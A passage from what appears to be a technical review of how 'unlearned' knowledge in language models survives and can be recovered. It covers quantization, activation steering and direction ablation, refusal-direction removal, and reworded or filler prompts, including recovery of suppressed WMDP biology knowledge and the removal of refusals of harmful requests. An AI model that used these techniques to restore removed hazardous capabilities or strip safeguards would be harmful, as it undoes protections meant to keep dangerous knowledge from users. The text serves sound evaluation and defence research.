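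Gradient ascent alone was one exception. It scored zero at every precision, but the model could also no longer answer any questions about the retain set. Another was a model trained to refuse, tested on RWKU, a benchmark about famous people. Unlearning had lowered its score on fill-in-the-blank questions only a little, from 85.9 to 76.6, and quantization lowered it further, to 66.6. Zhang and colleagues attribute the second drop to general damage. On ordinary questions, the model's score rose from 25.7 to 47.3 after quantization.

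Recovery also depends on how the unlearning was done. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) ran the same methods on the same novels with Llama-2-7B. After unlearning by gradient ascent with the KL penalty, their model still recited nothing at 4 bits, and its score on questions about the novels fell from 34.6 to 23.6. They attribute their results to updates too small to survive rounding, but these baselines show no recovery.

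### What a comparison of rounded weights can locate

An investigator who has the checkpoints from before and after unlearning can quantize both and mark the weights that round to the same value. At those weights, the edit was too small to survive rounding. This gives information about how unlearning blocked the fact, but not about where the fact is stored, because a quantized model that has returned to roughly its original state could hold the fact anywhere.

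Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, mapped the weight changes in a Llama-2-7B model that had unlearned news articles by gradient difference. The weights had changed by 0.00003 on average, and 83 percent of them had not changed at all.

| Precision | Step size | Weights with the same rounded value | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 0.000065 | 87.2% | 74 to 92% |
| 8 bits | 0.0167 | 99.2% | nearly all above 99% |
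| 4 bits | 0.268 | 100.0% | all above 99.9% |

At 4 bits, where the knowledge returns, every layer looks the same, so the map can't be used to locate anything. The layers differ clearly only on the 16-bit grid, and an investigator could see those differences just as well by subtracting one set of weights from the other.

The share of matching weights is also a poor guide to behaviour. It is already 99 percent at 8 bits, yet the unlearning held in the 8-bit models Zhang and colleagues tested. The few weights that still differ may carry enough of the edit to preserve the forgetting, which fits the averaging argument above. The map also exaggerates the overlap, because it uses a single step for the whole model. With a separate step for each weight matrix, the overlap at 4 bits was 99.94 percent. Practical quantizers use much finer steps. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026)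 puts the narrowest interval of NF4, a common 4-bit format, at about 0.00084 for the MLP weights of Llama-3.1-8B. With a step that small, a change of 0.00003 would cross a boundary about 4 percent of the time.

Sadhu and colleagues plotted the size of the change to each weight. Under the existing methods they tested, typical changes were 47 to 828 times smaller than the quantization interval. Limiting gradient ascent to layers 14 to 16 made the changes larger, but they were still smaller than the interval. The plots don't show which changes block the answer.

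Even a map with sharp contrasts would need careful interpretation, because whether an edit survives depends on the neighbouring weights. If the largest weight in the earlier example were 1.6, the step would be 0.2, and the edit from 0.44 to 0.46 would vanish too. A more informative experiment would be to quantize one layer at a time, keeping the others at full precision, and check which layer's rounding brings the passage back. This would be similar to restoring one layer's original weights, and redundant blocks could make the results misleading in the same way, but it wouldn't require the original model.

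### Making the edit large enough to survive

If edits fail because they are too small, the obvious remedy is to make them larger. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate to 10⁻⁴, ten times the usual value. To limit the damage, they updated only the *salient* modules, meaning the attention or MLP blocks where the forget-set loss has the largest gradients. For module i, with weights θᵢ, the saliency score is

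sᵢ = ‖∇L_forget with respect to θᵢ‖,

and they trained only the top 1 to 10 percent of modules. They call the method SURE.

On the novels, SURE cut the 4-bit verbatim score from 75.6 to 16.4 for gradient ascent with the KL penalty and from 70.9 to 16.1 for NPO with the KL penalty. Knowledge of the plot was harder to remove. The NPO model scored 36.9 on questions about the novels, almost the same as the quantized original model's 36.8, and its score on the retain set fell from 50.4 to 34.9. With gradient difference, SURE lowered the score on a general test of factual knowledge from 6.7 to zero at full precision.

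Under SURE, which restricts the edit to salient modules, three of the four methods had full-precision retain-set scores of 46 to 49. Their scores fell to between 0 and 2 when the researchers used the high learning rate on every module. The fourth method, NPO with retain-set training, did better without the restriction. The researchers didn't compare the salient modules with an equal number chosen at random, so the benefit may come from editing fewer modules rather than the right ones. They also chose the modules using gradients, and had inferred from quantization only that the edit should be larger.

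Mishra and Mehreen tried to build robustness into the training objective. QUAIL compares the unlearned model's score for each possible next token, z′ₖ, with the original's, zₖ, and penalizes differences smaller than half a margin m:

(1/K) · Σ max(0, m/2 − |z′ₖ − zₖ|),

where K is the number of tokens and m is 1. They argue that outputs this far apart require weight changes large enough to cross a rounding boundary. That doesn't follow, since many tiny changes can add up to a large difference in the output, which is how ordinary unlearning works at full precision.

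Their results support this doubt. At 4 bits, plain gradient difference had a verbatim score of 24.4 and a knowledge score of 49.5 on the news articles. The best of ten QUAIL settings scored 24.2 and 47.4, but its retain-set score was also lower (45.6 compared with 49.0). The setting the paper singles out had a verbatim score of 35.0, close to the quantized original model's 36.2. Mishra and Mehreen nonetheless conclude that QUAIL substantially reduces recovery. The method also needs extra memory to store the original model's outputs for every forget-set example, and it is sensitive to its settings.

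In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) instead think that unlearning settles in a narrow region of weight space where forgetting holds, and that rounding errors push the model out of it. When they moved an unlearned model's weights in random directions, the forget-set loss changed much faster than the retain-set loss. To make unlearning withstand quantization, they simulate rounding during training on rows of weights that matter far more to forgetting than to retention, and update only the layers with the highest ratio of forget-set to retain-set gradients. The next table gives 4-bit scores on the news articles for gradient ascent with the KL penalty.

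| Model | Verbatim text | Forgotten knowledge | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 33.8 | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| SURE | 19.3 | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | 22.2 | 33.0 | 38.9 |
| Retain-only | 18.5 | 36.0 | 46.5 |

The gain over SURE is mainly in retained knowledge. Training with simulated rounding would help under either diagnosis, so the gain doesn't show which one is right. A direct test would be to add random noise as large as the rounding errors to the unlearned model. If the passages returned as often as they do after quantization, the block would be fragile in general, and a map of vanished edits would explain little of the recovery.

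Sadhu and colleagues enforce a minimum size for the edit. They first estimate how far gradient ascent can move n weights if the retain-set loss may rise by at most ε:

|change per weight| ≤ √(2ε / (nF)),

where F is the average Fisher information of those weights on the retain set. With ε = 0.02 and F around 1, an edit spread over all 8 billion weights can move each by about 0.000002. Only about 57,000 weights could move by a full NF4 interval. Their method, MANSU, picks MLP layers by causal attribution and enlarges every smaller change there to the width of the narrowest interval. It alters about 3 percent of the weights, or some 250 million, and MMLU accuracy stayed within three points of the original, so the estimate seems far too pessimistic. Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell by a further four points at 4 bits. The paper says that every enlarged change is certain to survive, but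 NF4's intervals are uneven, and a change as wide as the narrowest can still fall inside a wider one.

### When nothing comes back at 4 bits

Several newer methods keep most of their forgetting without a term for rounding. In Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, the method (MASC) computes a margin for each token of the forgotten text:

margin = z(right token) − log Σ exp z(alternative),

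where the sum covers the model's top few alternatives. (The full version has a scaling factor.) Training lowers the margin only where the right token is still too far ahead, and stops once few such tokens remain. The table gives results on the novels.

| Model | Verbatim text, full → 4 bits | Forgotten knowledge, full → 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Retain-only | 14.5 → 14.0 | 30.3 → 24.4 |
| NPO + KL penalty | 0.0 → 49.2 | 23.3 → 36.0 |
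| SimNPO | 0.0 → 71.3 | 0.0 → 34.0 |
| RMU | 11.1 → 8.4 | 22.4 → 11.2 |
| MASC | 0.9 → 0.9 | 30.9 → 25.5 |

MASC took 65 seconds, compared with about 43 minutes for NPO with the KL penalty. Quantizing to 4 bits raised MASC's knowledge score on the news articles from 19.4 to 28.8, still below the retain-only model's 35.4. But even before quantization, MASC had lost more than half of the knowledge it was supposed to retain.

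Part of the explanation may be that Di Gennaro and colleagues trained *LoRA* adapters, small add-on matrices, and left the original weights frozen. Abitante and colleagues argue that adapters tolerate higher learning rates and so produce larger changes once merged into the weights. Their gradient-ascent model with the KL penalty, when trained using adapters, scored zero on questions about the novels at both precisions. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou, 2026) concentrates the edit in a few layers and also reports less recovery than competing methods at 8 and 4 bits. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery on MUSE or WMDP, but some loss of general ability at 4 bits.

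A null result means little if the model had barely forgotten anything. The adapter model from Abitante and colleagues scored 60.1 on the news articles at full precision, against 63.7 for the original, so rounding had almost no forgetting to undo. Sadhu and colleagues found the same pattern in several methods that seemed to withstand quantization. Rounding can also hide a recovery by damaging the model, so the right comparisons are the quantized original and the quantized retain-only model.

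Even when substantial forgetting survives quantization, the result shows only that the edit withstands rounding. A large edit that only blocks access to knowledge passes this test as easily as one that erases it. RMU passes in the table above, although fine-tuning easily reverses it. The collapsed Yi-6B model that Xu and colleagues attacked also withstood rounding, but not relearning.

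## Steering activations and removing directions

Rounding disturbs every weight at once, so it can show that a block is fragile but not what the block does. Steering is more selective because an investigator chooses the depth, direction and size of the change to a model's activations, then checks whether the answer returns. It can also succeed where rounding fails. Rounding an RMU model to 4 bits did not bring back the forgotten knowledge, but removing one direction per topic from an RMU model's activations undoes more than half of RMU's effect on biology questions.

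### Computing a direction

A steering vector is usually an average difference between two sets of activations from the same layer and token position. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations in the two runs of pair i, then over n pairs

v = (1/n) · Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ).

Whatever varies from one pair to the next tends to cancel, and what separates the two sets consistently remains. *Steering* adds a multiple of v to the activation h while the model runs:

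h → h + αv,

where α is the strength and may be negative. *Direction ablation* first scales v to length 1, which gives û, and then removes however much of û the activation contains:

h → h − (h · û)û.

Suppose unlearning adds a large signal along the third axis, so that a question about forgotten material gives h = (3, 1, 40) and an ordinary question gives h = (2, 5, 1). Ablating the third axis leaves (3, 1, 0) and (2, 5, 0), which hardly affects the ordinary question. Subtracting a fixed vector of (0, 0, 38) instead gives (3, 1, 2) and (2, 5, −37), which removes most of the added signal from the first activation but badly distorts the second. An attacker can also make the ablation permanent by editing every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that it can no longer write along û.

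The choice of pairs determines what the direction means.

| Activations compared | What the difference should contain | Needs the original model? |
|---|---|---|
| Original and unlearned model, same forgotten questions | The change that unlearning made | Yes |
| Unlearned model only, forgotten and other questions | The block, mixed with the subject matter | No |
| Unlearned model only, a question and a version with the names replaced | What the model still associates with the names | No |

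Repeating the intervention one layer at a time can show the depth at which the block acts. Steering before the layers that create the block should do little, because those layers will write the blocking signal again. Steering far after them may be too late, because the layers in between have already run on activations altered by the block. The range of layers where steering recovers the capability therefore narrows down the block's depth. Ablating a direction at every layer, which is common, identifies the direction but not the depth.

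If recovery peaks when the investigator subtracts about as much as unlearning added, the intervention is probably cancelling the block. But if recovery requires subtracting far more, the model may just be giving more answers of every kind.

### RMU floods the residual stream

In 2024, researchers compared the activations of Zephyr-7B and its publicly released RMU version at the last token of hazardous prompts. The activations pointed in nearly the same direction until the output of layer 8, the highest layer that RMU changes, where they diverged sharply. The RMU model's activations also had a much larger norm there.

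RMU's training loss explains both changes. It trains the model to add a large amount of a fixed random direction, u, to its activations when the topic is hazardous. Each later layer rescales its input to a standard size before using it, so a large amount of u shrinks everything else. In the example above, the first number is 7 percent of the length of (3, 1, 40) but 95 percent of the length of (3, 1, 0).

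The researchers looked for the disruptive signal by averaging the difference between the two models' activations on hazardous prompts, separately for biology and cybersecurity. They then removed both directions at once. Before the ablation, the RMU model answered a question about a processor feature with a string of disconnected words; afterward, it gave a sensible explanation. On a biology question, however, the ablated model fluently denied a fact that the original model had stated correctly, so restoring coherence did not always restore the knowledge.

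On WMDP, the ablation closed about 71 percent of the accuracy gap between the RMU model and the original on biology questions, and about 45 percent on cybersecurity questions. Based on the accuracies Li and colleagues reported for Zephyr, that would bring the biology score to about 54 percent.

The researchers inferred that RMU has a shallow mechanism, the flood, which ablation removes, and a deeper one that keeps the remaining knowledge out of reach afterwards. They suggested that RMU creates the flood by repurposing MLP units that respond to hazardous text. RMU's code trains only the MLPs' output weights, so a unit that used to add something useful on a biology question may now add u instead. Ablation can remove u, but it can't restore the unit's old contribution. In this report's terms, this would be damage to storage, because the value vectors would have been overwritten. Preliminary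 tests of the repurposing idea were inconclusive.

I doubt that much of the deeper part is lost storage. Sharma and Trivedi later recovered almost all of the accuracy by restoring layer 6 alone, which left any overwritten units in layers 7 and 8 unchanged. The remaining gap may instead come from the ablation, because an average taken at one token position only approximates the flood, and removing one direction per topic leaves any smaller distortions in place.

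### Three probes on six unlearned models

In 2026, a researcher applied the same ablation to six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from which different methods had removed the WMDP biology knowledge. Two of the methods used ILU, an addition to RMU or NPO meant to help forgetting survive later fine-tuning. Another, IDK-AP, trains the model to say it doesn't know. The researcher also fine-tuned each model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems with no biology. The original model answered 73.2 percent of the biology questions correctly.

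| Method | Biology accuracy after unlearning | After ablation (share of gap closed) | After fine-tuning on mathematics | MMLU, before → after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0 | 53.9 (57%) | 69.5 | 62.5 → 59.2 |
| RMU + ILU | 34.3 | 57.9 (61%) | 57.8 | 65.3 → 59.4 |
| NPO | 26.6 | 56.4 (64%) | 49.3 | 54.6 → 52.8 |
| IDK-AP | 34.9 | 42.1 (19%) | 40.4 | 47.3 → 41.1 |
| Gradient difference | 26.4 | no confirmed recovery | 54.1 | 24.9 → 54.7 |
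| NPO + ILU | 27.2 | no confirmed recovery | 44.3 | 54.7 → 57.1 |

Random directions produced no significant recovery, and ablation left MMLU scores about the same. The ablation figures are the best results from several settings, including 16 combinations of layer and averaging method for each of the last four models, so they somewhat overstate how well ablation works.

In the RMU row, ablation left 19 points of the gap, but fine-tuning on mathematics left fewer than 4. Mathematics problems can't have taught the model biology, so most of the knowledge that ablation failed to recover must still have been in the weights. This RMU model was different from the Zephyr one, but the result shows that knowledge an ablation fails to recover has not necessarily been erased.

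The gains in the table mean different things. Gradient difference had severely damaged the model, and fine-tuning raised its MMLU score by 30 points, so its gain in biology may be part of a general improvement. The NPO model produced incoherent text whatever the input, even after ablation had more than doubled its accuracy. It evidently gave the right letter the highest score more often, but it could not explain an answer.

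The researcher therefore read a small sample of free-text answers. On questions where ablation had changed a wrong choice to the right one, the model's reasoning supported the new choice 40 percent of the time for RMU and 47 percent for RMU with ILU. On questions the models had answered correctly all along, the figures were 63 and 60 percent. Some of the poor reasoning comes from the unlearned models themselves, but a correct choice recovered by ablation is still less likely to reflect usable knowledge than one that was already correct.

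A third probe tested whether the models were just refusing to answer. Earlier research had found that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in their activations. The researcher could isolate a clean refusal direction only in the RMU model with ILU, where removing it cut refusals of harmful requests from 98 percent to zero. Biology accuracy didn't improve, and the confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points. Removing a different direction from the same model recovered 24 points, so the block on its biology knowledge is evidently separate from ordinary refusal.

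### LUNAR and a nearly rank-one edit

LUNAR is an unlearning method that retrains only the output matrix of one MLP, which writes to the residual stream. On questions the model is meant to forget, the retrained matrix redirects activations toward states that lead to the answer "I don't know". The edit's location is known, so it is a good test of whether a sweep can find it.

In another 2026 analysis, a researcher used LUNAR to make Llama-2-7B forget synthetic legal contracts and then subtracted the original matrix from the edited one. The difference was close to *rank one*, which means that it is roughly a single column vector times a single row vector:

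ΔW ≈ s · u · tᵀ.

For an MLP whose units have coefficients c, the edit adds s(t · c)u to the output. The vector t detects the forgotten questions, and the edit pushes the output for each of them in the same direction, u, by varying amounts. Ablating u restored the right answer to every forgotten question.

That test required the original weights. The researcher then tried to find the edit without them by comparing the unlearned model's activations on questions it refused with those on questions it answered. Across the 32 layers, the difference was by far the largest at layer 22, where LUNAR had made its edit. The direction found there had a cosine similarity of 0.988 with the true one. Ablating the found direction at half strength recovered 45 percent of the answers. Weaker ablation gave plausible but wrong answers, and stronger ablation gave garbage.

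It is unclear why such a close match recovered less than half as much. A cosine of 0.988 still leaves about 15 percent of the push outside the estimated direction, which could matter if the push is large. The estimate also mixes the block with the subject matter, because the refused questions were about different contracts from the answered ones. Removing the estimated direction at full strength may have removed information the model needed.

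The researcher trained the same model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, rewarding sampled answers that resembled the correct ones. The share of questions it answered correctly on the first try rose from 5 to 60 percent. Training may have taught the model some of these answers, since the reward depended on them, although before training the model had already answered about 30 percent of the questions correctly at least once in 16 tries. The weight changes were concentrated in layers below 22 and left the edited matrix mostly unchanged, so training had bypassed the block rather than reversed it. The activation sweep found the right layer, but an investigator who looked only at the weight changes would have searched the wrong ones.

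### Steering toward a subject

The directions so far point along the block. Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering*, instead tried to strengthen what the unlearned model still associated with a name. For each question Q, they had GPT-4 suggest replacements for the telling names, so that "Who is Harry Potter's best male friend?" became a question about somebody else. The steering vector at layer l is

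S(Q) = A(Q) − (1/N) · Σ A(Q*ₙ),

where A is the unlearned model's activation at that layer and Q*₁ to Q*_N are the anonymized versions. They added twice this vector just before the last layer, and only while the model was generating the first token of its answer.

The steering attack was tested on a Llama-2 chat model that had unlearned Harry Potter, using 62 questions and 2,000 sampled answers to each. Each answer was scored by how often its most frequent word appeared in the whole sample. This score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.98 for the original model, 0.75 for the unlearned model and 0.92 for the steered one. The steering vector came entirely from the unlearned model, so no donor could have supplied the answers.

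The method failed on narrower facts. On 40 TOFU questions about two fictitious authors, the right answers were as frequent with steering as without it, or rarer, in almost every case. Seyitoğlu and colleagues also tried steering on single facts that ROME, a model-editing method, had replaced with false ones. It moved the model away from the false answer but didn't restore the true one. Where the right answer did appear among the likely ones, they attribute this to the name, which suggested a nationality, as "Aino Varjola" suggests Finland.

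They attribute the difference to how broad the subject is. A model connects Harry Potter to his best friend in many ways, through his school, his adventures and the many articles about him, and strengthening the subject restores some of these connections. It may have only one connection between a fictitious author and a birthplace. This is plausible, but the three experiments also used different unlearning methods and different models, and the two failures involved much smaller models, Phi-1.5 and GPT-2 XL. Having one model unlearn both a broad subject and a narrow one by the same method would test the explanation more directly.

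### A direction taken from other facts

Steering can recover TOFU facts when it targets the block instead. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on it. They then trained the models to forget two authors, mainly by teaching them to prefer "I don't know" to the right answer.

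Xiang and colleagues compared the original and unlearned models' activations on the last token of each forgotten question to see where unlearning had acted. The activations stayed very similar through about the first two thirds of the layers and diverged sharply after that. The researchers conclude that unlearning mostly changes the later layers, where the model turns its knowledge into words, and leaves the earlier processing intact. Chinese was a partial exception, with larger changes in the middle layers.

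If unlearning causes a change at the author's name, this comparison could place it too late, as could the patching scores taken at the answer position. The results across languages also suggest that the block isn't confined to layers that produce one language. A model that had learned the facts in Turkish scored only 11 percent when asked about them in English, yet unlearning them in English lowered its Turkish score by 55 points, from 99 percent.

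Xiang and colleagues took care to keep the forgotten facts out of their steering vector:

1. Choose other authors, whom the unlearned model still remembers.
2. Starting again from the original model, unlearn those authors instead. This gives an auxiliary model.
3. Run the original and auxiliary models on English questions about those authors, and average the difference in their activations at each layer.
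4. Subtract that average from the activations of the model that forgot the first two authors, and ask about those two.

Applying a steering vector computed from English questions to Qwen's middle and later layers recovered more than half of the lost English performance. In Gemma, it recovered about 90 percent. The vector also helped in the other four languages, and one computed from Chinese questions worked too. Random vectors of the same size had much weaker effects. The method also worked on Gemma models unlearned by gradient ascent and NPO.

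The paper acknowledges that these figures are upper bounds, because the researchers tuned the strength on the forgotten questions themselves. The strengths were also very large. In Qwen, they subtracted a vector between 0.5 and 0.8 times as long as the activation, at three layers in a row. In Gemma, it was between 0.8 and 1.2 times as long, at seven layers. In the layers where the two models' activations were still nearly identical, unlearning can't have added a vector that large, so subtracting it must do more than cancel the edit. It may push the model away from saying "I don't know" in general, which would also explain why a vector from one set of authors works on another.

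### Detecting suppression from geometry

In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) look for suppressed knowledge without an attack. For each question about a subject, they subtract the model's activation on an anonymized version from its activation on the original. They argue that these differences should point in similar directions if the model contains knowledge of the subject and scatter if it doesn't. They call this scattering *activation fragmentation*.

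To measure the scatter, they split the questions into ten batches, find the average direction in each, and compute the mean squared distance between pairs of batches. If c is the mean cosine similarity between the batch directions, one version of their score is

AUSS = 2 − 2c.

The score is 0 for identical directions and 2 for unrelated ones. In all ten models tested, Harry Potter scored lower than TOFU's invented authors, which none of the models had seen, but the margin varied. In Llama-3-8B, Harry Potter scored 0.42 and the invented authors 1.27, while in Qwen2.5-14B the scores were 1.12 and 1.15.

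The comparison has a serious confound. The Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, and their anonymized versions repeat the same substitutions, such as "Alex Ryden" for the hero. The TOFU questions were sampled randomly from a set covering 200 authors, each with a different replacement name, so the differences between the original and anonymized questions would scatter even in a model that knew every author. Peleg and colleagues added Star Wars, but it is also a single fictional world. A fairer test would use a hundred questions about a single invented world.

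The attacks are a better test of whether the score detects suppression. Peleg and colleagues used five methods to unlearn Harry Potter, Star Wars or Shakespeare from three models, then attacked the results in four ways. Across about 45 unlearned models, AUSS had a correlation of −0.51 with the success of the attack that gives the model five worked examples. Models with tighter clusters recovered more, as the theory predicts. But AUSS had a correlation of 0.00 with the success of steering, and close to zero with that of optimized suffixes and a test for training data. Another of their measures, based on entropy, did correlate with steering, at +0.48, but the sign is the opposite of what the theory predicts, since more scatter went with more recovery.

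Even the correlation of −0.51 is hard to interpret, because the worked examples recovered almost nothing. Out of 25 questions, no unlearned model gained more than two correct answers, and some lost three. If the correlation was computed from total accuracy rather than the gain, it may mostly reflect what each model could answer without the examples.

The table gives some of the individual Harry Potter runs, which show the problem more clearly. A steering score of 0.5 means steering made no difference, and a higher score means it brought back words from the right answers.

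| Model | AUSS | Steering score | Gain from worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 0.594 | 0.423 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 0.595 | 0.896 | −0.04 |
| Llama-3-8B, gradient ascent | 0.534 | 0.500 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 0.534 | 0.433 | +0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NPO | 0.569 | 0.744 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gradient ascent | 0.275 | 0.500 | 0.00 |

With RMU, the geometry hardly changed and steering recovered a good deal of knowledge, which is the agreement an auditor would hope for. After gradient ascent on Qwen, the AUSS indicated more knowledge of Harry Potter than in the original model, yet neither attack recovered anything. Gradient ascent may have pushed every question on the subject into much the same internal state, which would produce a cluster as tight as one produced by knowledge. An auditor therefore can't use a low AUSS alone to distinguish a model that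 retains hidden knowledge from one that has collapsed on that subject.

Peleg and colleagues also looked for the layers where geometry best predicts each attack. The strongest correlations, −0.85 and −0.89, were around layers 28 and 29. They were calculated from 11 and 15 models and selected from more than 4,000 combinations of layer, measure and attack. They remain significant after a statistical correction for that search, but would need replication before anyone used them to choose a layer to edit.

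### What the direction contains

RMU's direction is a random vector drawn before training began, so it contains no biology. LUNAR's direction points toward "I don't know", and Xiang and colleagues derived theirs from questions about other people. None of these vectors could have supplied the answers, so the unlearned models must still have held them. For the same reason, the vectors don't show where the answers are stored. Deleting such a direction from the weights would undo the unlearning, and reinforcing it would only strengthen the block.

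Some directions contain part of the answer. On a single question, the difference between the original and unlearned models' activations after the last layer is largely the original model's answer, and subtracting it would amount to patching. Averaging over many questions with different answers removes most of this answer information. The question-specific vectors from Seyitoğlu and colleagues are a more useful exception. Just before the last layer, the difference between the real and anonymized questions probably includes a faint preference for the right answer, which steering then amplifies. The vector shows what information has reached the end of the network, but not which layer it came from.

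A direction may be most useful as preparation for tracing where a fact is stored. Once ablation makes the unlearned model answer "Turku" again, an investigator can keep the direction ablated and trace the fact in that model, for example by disrupting the activations at Varjola's name and finding which MLP outputs restore the answer. This requires no donor, and it searches the weights that the developer wants to clean. None of the studies above tried this. It would miss any knowledge that the ablation fails to unlock, which was a substantial share in the Llama-3 RMU model.

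## What changed prompts can and cannot locate

With a changed prompt, the investigator asks the unlearned model about the same fact in different words, without interfering with the model while it runs, as steering does. If it now answers "Turku", the weights left after unlearning were enough to produce the answer. Unless the new wording contained a hint, the model must still hold the fact and a working readout for it. This recovery is hard for a developer to dismiss, because ordinary users can trigger it without access to the weights.

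When a reworded prompt recovers a fact, that is much weaker evidence of where the fact is than of whether the model still has it. New wording can change the activations in every layer, so the successful and failed runs differ almost everywhere, and comparing them doesn't single out a layer. The two wordings may also rely on different parts of the model. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) used three existing methods to find the MLP units that contributed most to a model's answer, and repeated the search for several paraphrases of each question. For 77 percent of facts in LLaMA3-8B, all three methods found that only about 3 percent of the units turned up for more than one paraphrase.

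Some of that disagreement could be noise in the methods. But when the researchers zeroed the weights of the units they found for one wording, the erasure scored 0.34 on that wording and 0.04 on the paraphrases, where 1 is complete success. The units evidently mattered for the wording used to find them. A prompt that gets past a block may therefore reveal a readout used for only a few wordings.

### Scoring the words in a question

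Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, looked for the effects of unlearning in the prompt itself. They delete one token from a question and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. If x is the question, xᵢ one of its tokens and y the answer, the token's contribution is

C(xᵢ, y) = LP(x, y) − LP(x without xᵢ, y),

where LP is the log-probability of the answer, averaged over its tokens. Suppose that "Turku" has a log-probability of −0.2 after the full question and −2.7 after the question without "born". The contribution of "born" is then 2.5. The tokens with the largest positive contributions are the *key tokens*.

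The researchers applied six unlearning methods to news articles, the Harry Potter novels and WMDP's biology questions, using three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They compared each question's key tokens before and after unlearning, and counted the model's focus as unchanged if the two sets had a cosine similarity above 0.5. If the key tokens were "Harry" and "Potter" before and only "Harry" after, the similarity would be 0.71.

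They then tried to restore the focus. For each question that the original model had answered correctly, they took its key tokens from that model, added the question word, and appended a sentence such as "Your answer should focus on How, Northern." They tried different subsets of the key tokens and always took the model's most probable output. For comparison, they also randomly sampled several answers to the unchanged question. The table gives averages over the six methods, in percent.

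| Data | Focus unchanged, answer survived | Focus unchanged, answer forgotten | Forgotten answers recovered by repeated sampling | Forgotten answers recovered by emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 69.6 | 35.4 | 33.8 | 51.2 |
| Novels | 49.6 | 28.2 | 15.3 | 30.7 |
| WMDP | 24.3 | 18.0 | 31.3 | 54.4 |

Zhang, Qian and colleagues conclude that unlearning works by drawing the model's focus away from the words that support the right answer. However, they scored the tokens for the answer each model gave. A model that has forgotten a fact gives a different answer, which different words may well support, so some loss of focus would appear whatever the mechanism. Scoring the tokens for the right answer in both models would be a fairer test. The RMU results also fit the explanation poorly. On the news questions that the RMU models had forgotten, the focus was unchanged 57 percent of the time,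 and emphasis recovered only 9.5 percent of the answers.

The recoveries are better evidence, because the emphasized words were already in the question and couldn't supply the answer. But the method gets many attempts. Five key tokens have 31 non-empty subsets, and a fact presumably counts as recovered if any of them works. On a four-option question, a model guessing independently each time has a 68 percent chance of being right at least once in four tries, so much of the WMDP figure could be due to luck. Names and figures from news articles are much harder to guess. Repeated sampling also benefits from luck, but comparing the two methods is fair only if both get the same number of tries. Emphasizing randomly chosen words from the question would be a useful control.

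Key tokens suggest which positions in the prompt to examine, but not which layer. Finding them this way requires the original model.

#### Reversible or destructive

The same researchers saved five checkpoints during each unlearning run, training slightly longer than usual. At each checkpoint they measured the recovery rate and the *destructive rate*, the share of answers that were irrelevant or nonsensical. No method kept both rates low. NPO with the KL penalty was easy to reverse at first and became destructive with more training. RMU was less prone to collapse, but further training did little to lower its recovery rate.

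They call this a dilemma and attribute it to losses that penalize every token in the forget set. Such a loss weakens the model's response to a name, but also to words like "when" and "get", which the model needs to answer other questions. In the collapsed models they examined, no word in the prompt had much influence on the output.

Observing this dilemma in six methods doesn't prove that reliable unlearning is impossible, though. Apart from lucky guesses, a model trained only on the retain data should avoid both failures, so suitable weights exist even if these methods don't find them.

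### Eight methods under reworded questions

A model could also fail a test because it doesn't give its answer in the expected form. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) found that simple prompting could raise accuracy on unlearning benchmarks by up to 1,750 percent. A score can only rise that much if it starts below about 5 percent. On four-option questions, that would be far worse than guessing, which suggests that the model often wasn't giving a valid answer.

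Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested this explanation on eight unlearning methods and three model families (Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3). They reworded WMDP's biology questions as conversations or poems, translated them, replaced technical terms, or put irrelevant text in front. They measured the results in three ways:

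- *Outputs*: whether the next token was the right letter.
- *Logits*: which of the four letters had the highest score, even if the model's actual output was something else.
- *Probes*: whether linear probes could read the right answer at each layer.

The unlearned models' logits mostly agreed closely with their outputs, which suggests that formatting problems were not hiding much knowledge. RMU was a partial exception. Only about 40 percent of its outputs were valid letters, but about 40 percent of those were correct, well above the 25 percent expected from guessing. On the questions where it produced something else, its highest-scoring letter was correct only 25 percent of the time, so the invalid outputs lowered RMU's raw score without hiding knowledge. About 90 percent of ELM's outputs were valid, so formatting could explain little of its low score.

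The next table gives accuracy by logits for two unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B. The original model scored 66.5 percent.

| Prompt | ELM | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 30% | 30% |
| Rewritten as a poem | 33% | 31% |
| English filler in front | 40% | 32% |
| Latin filler in front | 40% | 33% |
| Hindi filler in front | 57% | 31% |
| Question translated into Hindi | 29% | 28–30% |

Adding a passage of meaningless Hindi to the prompt closed about three quarters of the accuracy gap between the ELM model and the original. The passage can't have taught the model any biology, so most of the knowledge ELM was meant to remove must have remained in the weights. Hindi filler also raised accuracy substantially in ELM versions of Mistral and Llama 3. Translating the question into Hindi didn't help, but Zephyr may be poor at answering in Hindi. Jang, Hossain and colleagues don't settle why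 the filler works and suggest looking at how the text splits into tokens. Hindi filler probably takes up more tokens than English filler, so comparing the two at equal token counts would show whether length matters more than language.

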